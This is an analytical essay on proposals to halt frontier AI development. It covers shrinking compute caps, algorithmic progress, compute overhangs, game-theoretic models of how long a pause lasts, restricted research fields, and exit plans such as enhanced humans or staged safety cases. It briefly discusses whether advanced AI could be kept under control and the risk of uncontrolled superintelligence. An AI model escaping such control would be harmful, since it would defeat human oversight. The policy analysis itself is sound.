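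Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, inspectors will have to monitor machines a third as powerful as the year before to block it. Their draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips unregistered. On that trend, the limit would have to fall to one chip after two and a half years, and to a home computer after three and a half to five. The ceiling on training would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 1.7 × 10^19 in ten years, an amount a home computer could do in under two days. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

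Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another such idea could arrive with little warning.

A cap might slow the search for better methods, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing they have used to develop past improvements. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two strong open models whose developers published a lot of detail. For each improvement, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the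 36 would have fitted under various caps.

About half of the improvements in AI methods that Barnett studied could have been developed even under a very strict cap, whether it limited compute to the amount that trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, or hardware to eight H100 chips, half the number the draft agreement allows without registration. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine, 1/250 of the draft's reporting threshold. Nine of the improvements needed almost no operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these nine needed many chips at once, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run across chips, which used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the development of better methods dramatically. The same would apply to countries that stayed outside an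 agreement and could no longer buy new chips.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research used more computing than he counted. They also leave out anything that closed companies keep secret. The computing used to develop new methods has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and by 2028 a typical new method would use 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, so a cap might stop more of them in future. But these figures reflect a period when computing was plentiful and researchers had no reason to use less. Barnett suggests that scarcity could push them towards methods that need little computing, which a cap can't stop.

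*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress under a cap. It attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from older networks to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs, and the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year, so much of the yearly gain may have come from that growth. If only the other 12% continued, a threefold yearly gain would fall to about 1.14-fold, and a tenfold gain would take more than 17 years instead of about two.

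That illustration is optimistic, since the 88% depends on extrapolation and the next important idea may work just as well in small runs. The two studies are still compatible, because finding new methods has taken little compute while the methods have helped mostly at large scale. A cap would probably slow progress without stopping it, but nobody has measured by how much.

### More chips and a faster restart

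Hardware adds to the problem. Barnett uses an estimate that the computing a dollar can buy for AI training grows by about 30% a year, so the same budget would buy 14 times as much after ten years. Even if nobody made chips for training, companies that make chips for games, simulations or finished AI models would add to the world's stock of chips. If those chips could also train AI, a large reserve of computing power would be available when the halt ended, which researchers call a compute overhang.

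The economist Li Gan models how a pause affects later research speed in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, dated November 2026. In the model, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to get from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The company's compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and quadrupling compute doubles research speed. After a one-year pause, the company therefore resumes research at twice its earlier speed.

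A second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a rival country six months behind the leader. If the leader halts, the rival can catch up by copying the leader's methods and doing its own research. If both sides keep a pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the rival would need less time to close it in secret.

| Length of pause | Time from automated coding to expert-beating AI after the pause | Time a cheating rival needs to catch up |
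| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 8.6 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 5.7 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | – |

The five-year figure applies Gan's formula to a longer pause than he considers. It assumes that compute grows a thousandfold in five years, which would be unlikely if AI companies couldn't train new models. But it shows how little warning people might get after a long halt that didn't restrict chip production.

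In the model, a fast restart isn't always more dangerous. Some of the danger builds up each month a powerful system is in use, and the rest comes from each step to a stronger system. A company that resumes with more computing spends less time at the dangerous later stages. Even if safety researchers learned nothing during a one-year pause, pausing at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, while pausing after month 13 would raise it. These results assume that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. If it does, for example because testers can't keep up, the extra computing built up during a pause could make the pause harmful.

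Extra computing could even reduce the risk of catastrophe if someone controlled the restart. After a year's wait, the company could repeat its original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it spent that year entirely on safety research and then used all its spare computing for the same purpose, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 2%, or to 8% if safety research were about a third less productive than assumed. Customers, including scientists, would have no use of the company's machines for 30 months. If the company instead began with 7.5 months of safety research, it could serve customers again after that, and the risk would be 8%.

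These risk estimates depend on the assumption that a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of all later danger. Gan fitted that number to judgments by the AI Futures Project, and no one has measured it. The model also starts with an AI considerably more capable than a halt today would allow.

Sterri and Skjelbred describe another kind of sudden restart in *Automation and Its Discontents*. If a ban covered the use of AI but not research, investors could pay for ever stronger systems and release them all at once when the ban ended. Nobody would have tested these systems gradually in ordinary use, and many people could lose their jobs at the same time.

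### Why an agreement may not last

The shrinking catch-up time also threatens the agreement. If one country starts building in secret, the other has to discover it and respond before falling behind. The less time there is, the more inspections the two sides need, and neither will pay more for inspections than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, the agreement is worth its cost as long as the rival needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which stops being true 18.9 months into the halt.

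Halving the price of inspections would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling the price would prevent any agreement. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and inspectors could confirm it, the agreement would hold for about 25 months. A two-month delay in responding would shorten it to 11 months. More evenly matched rivals have less time. On the first day, a rival with as much compute as the leader could already catch up in 4.4 months, so the two could not agree at Gan's basic price for inspections.

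Gan made up the values that countries place on survival and on winning, so these dates only illustrate how the parts of his model interact. He also sets inspections at the lowest level that makes cheating unattractive, and at that level a secret programme would still have a 68% chance of going undetected until it was too late. Governments that feared extinction would surely want a better chance of detecting one in time, which would cost more.

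The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have to last much longer than 18.9 months. Under it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. MIRI's draft envisions a halt lasting decades if necessary. Its limits on chip production would slow scientific computing more than any other clause in the long run, but they would also help the agreement last, because in Gan's model the catch-up time shrinks only while compute grows.

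Scher and colleagues worry about countries outside the agreement and about secret state projects inside it. If leaders suspected such a project, they would have to choose between trusting the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

### Research that would have to stop

Science outside AI could also undermine a halt by revealing other ways to build AI. The human brain shows that intelligence doesn't require a data centre. If neuroscientists worked out how the brain learns, 16 unregistered H100s might be fast enough to run something similar, since the brain performs an estimated 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second. Training it might even be legal. A brain performs roughly 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^25 operations in its first 20 years, and the draft permits training runs of up to 10^24 operations with approval. These estimates are very rough, and the memory needed could be an obstacle.

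Scher and colleagues expect methods other than today's deep learning would probably need far less computing, so their agreement would fail if one of them succeeded. They would therefore extend the research ban to any approach that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a similar concern about research on existing models. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect that partly understanding how language models work would let people build much more efficient AI long before anyone understood it well enough to make it safe.

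This creates a dilemma for people who want science to continue under a long halt. The longer the halt lasts, the more knowledge and hardware build up, and the more research governments have to restrict to stay safe. The draft would restrict AI methods and AI chips from the start. Pressure on other fields would probably grow in roughly this order:

| Field | Why governments might restrict it | What science would lose |
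| --- | --- | --- |
| General methods for training AI | They raise what a capped run can achieve | Better weather, protein and materials models |
| AI chips and their manufacture | They add to total computing | Faster supercomputers |
| Software that runs calculations on many chips | The same tricks speed up AI training | Faster simulations |
| Studies of how existing models work | They could lead to more efficient AI | Ways to check AI results, and part of safety research |
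| Brain mapping and models of learning | They could reveal another route to AI | Research on memory and brain disease |

Most laboratory biology, clinical medicine, geology and ecology would stay far down the list. But scientists in those fields use software and instruments from the fields near the top, so they would eventually notice the restrictions.

Scher and colleagues could argue that a strict ban on a narrow field at the start protects the other fields. If the ban stopped most progress in training methods, the caps would not need to fall and home computers would stay harmless. The ban would also need to cover only a relatively small number of people, since they think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills for such research. Inspectors could interview these people and protect whistleblowers.

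This answer is reasonable for a halt of five or ten years. Over several decades, though, students would learn the necessary skills in neighbouring subjects, and AI researchers who had moved into biology or physics would have taken their knowledge with them. Even if methods became only 10% more efficient each year, they would be about 300 times as efficient after 60 years. A training run at the draft's ceiling could then achieve what takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today, far more than GPT-4's training took.

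The start date of a halt also affects which AI tools scientists can keep using. The draft leaves finished models in use because Scher and colleagues don't think running today's models could cause a catastrophe. If, before a halt began, companies trained models that could cause one or could do much of AI research themselves, governments would have to control inference as well. Scientists would then lose tools that they would have kept under an earlier halt.

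### Enhanced researchers as an off-ramp

An off-ramp is a development that would allow a halt to end safely. Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that a halt can't last forever, and they don't want it to. They think a permanent one would probably require harsh control over what people think and do, and they want humanity's descendants to settle the stars. Their preferred off-ramp is biotechnology. They set out the argument there and in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the same website. It goes roughly as follows:

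1. Sooner or later, someone will find a much more efficient method or get around the ban, so the halt has to buy time for something.
2. Alignment can be solved in principle, but today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. Alchemists had the same problem, but they could survive their mistakes. Superintelligence may allow only one attempt.
3. AI can't take over the work, because a system able to solve the problem would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.
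4. Biotechnology could produce people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were fooling themselves and expect a plan to work only when it would.
5. Given years or decades, a large number of these people might solve alignment and design a safe superintelligence.

This plan needs only enough exceptional people for one problem, so it could succeed even if enhancement added almost nothing to general scientific progress.

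Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" whether the enhancement plan would work. They say they are not experts in the biotechnology, but that researchers in the field have told them of promising approaches. They want much more funding for this research and also want other paths explored. They don't offer enhancement as protection against an AI disaster in the next few years, and they argue that people who reject it can still support a halt.

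The fourth step has the least evidence. Studies of gifted children show that higher scorers later produce more papers and patents, but not that they are less likely to believe a wrong theory. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, who developed general relativity from very little evidence. But he also spent his last decades on a unified theory that failed, so even he could not always tell when his ideas were wrong.

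### Objections to waiting for them

Time is the most obvious difficulty. Choosing among embryos adds far too little intelligence, and if safe editing of many genes is 30 years away, the edited children would not start work on alignment until the 2080s. Editing adult brains would be quicker but is unproven. A halt that long would face every problem of shrinking caps and spreading restrictions, and most people alive today would die before it ended. For them, waiting makes sense only if disaster is otherwise close to certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

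Enhanced researchers could also seize power, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider a reasonable worry. They expect the problem to be manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. They add that such people, unlike an AI, would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. But ordinary human motives include ambition, and a team that could build the first safe superintelligence could gain more power than any government has ever had.

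Their own second step makes this worse, because if ordinary people can't tell a real solution to alignment from a false one, governments could not check the enhanced team's plan either. They would have to trust the team, much as they would have to trust an AI. Several independent teams could check one another, though they might all miss the same errors.

Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* criticizes the goal behind the plan. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI only until people can control it, and that they hope "posthumans", perhaps living as software, will replace the human species. It calls this an extreme form of eugenics. As evidence, it quotes Yudkowsky saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about one another and enjoy life. He added that people don't face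 that choice.

The charge of secrecy is only partly fair. Truthdig finds that the book leaves these hopes out, but the book's website says openly that humanity's descendants should become whatever they wish. The hopes don't affect whether a halt would reduce the risk of extinction, but they do matter for how the halt should end. People who want to preserve the human species as it is would not want enhanced researchers with different plans to decide when and how to build superintelligence.

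### Other ways to end a halt

Some critics of the MIRI draft think that it lacks an adequate exit plan and that a ban on AI research would slow alignment research too. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an alignment field with years of proven success, broad agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global supervision. They leave the details open, which is defensible because governments will know more in 20 years than they do now. But the halt therefore has no end date or clear test for ending, and safety researchers would have to build their record of success without newer models to study.

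The main alternative is to resume in stages under safety cases. A safety case is a detailed argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. Independent assessors have to accept it before a company can continue. Supporters would use stronger AI, under close control, to help solve alignment. If this worked, a halt might need to last only a few years, and scientists would get better tools along the way. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly or may not be under control. Much of the dispute is over whether an AI can be capable enough for the hard parts of alignment and still weak enough to control.

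Even good assessors might allow a lot of risk. The AI Futures Project suggested limiting each company to a 1% chance of catastrophe a month. With three companies at that limit for 30 months, the total chance would be about 59%. In the project's own example, safety cases lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that a limit on total risk would be a more direct control, but assessors would still have to estimate that risk, which no one yet knows how to do well.

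Other campaigners want to stop first and discuss later how the halt should end. They would use the time to improve how societies make decisions and to strengthen people's rights against companies and automated systems. Scher and colleagues also want time to address social problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. These reforms may be worth having, but they don't make AI safe, so ending the halt would still require a solution to alignment.

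Sterri and Skjelbred think workers who lose their jobs to AI could supply the political support for a lasting ban. They suggest letting automation go ahead quickly for now so that people feel the need for a ban, though they admit this is ethically dubious. A ban that depends on these workers' support could also be hard to lift. Workers would still fear for their jobs after researchers had solved alignment, and they might oppose alignment research itself because it could bring back the systems that replaced them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that labour movements would learn to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable.

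Truthdig and the campaign group Stop AI call for a permanent ban. Truthdig quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. An AI that keeps rewriting itself would need a guarantee that every new version is as safe as the last, and he thinks no such guarantee is possible. If he is right, all plans to end a halt once alignment is solved will fail.

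A permanent ban would also have to work forever. If it had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Supporters can answer that a failed ban might be repaired, because the first people to break it might not succeed in building superintelligence, while a superintelligence that went wrong could not be undone. Meanwhile, the losses to science from a computing freeze would slowly grow, and any research that governments stopped to protect the ban would add to them.
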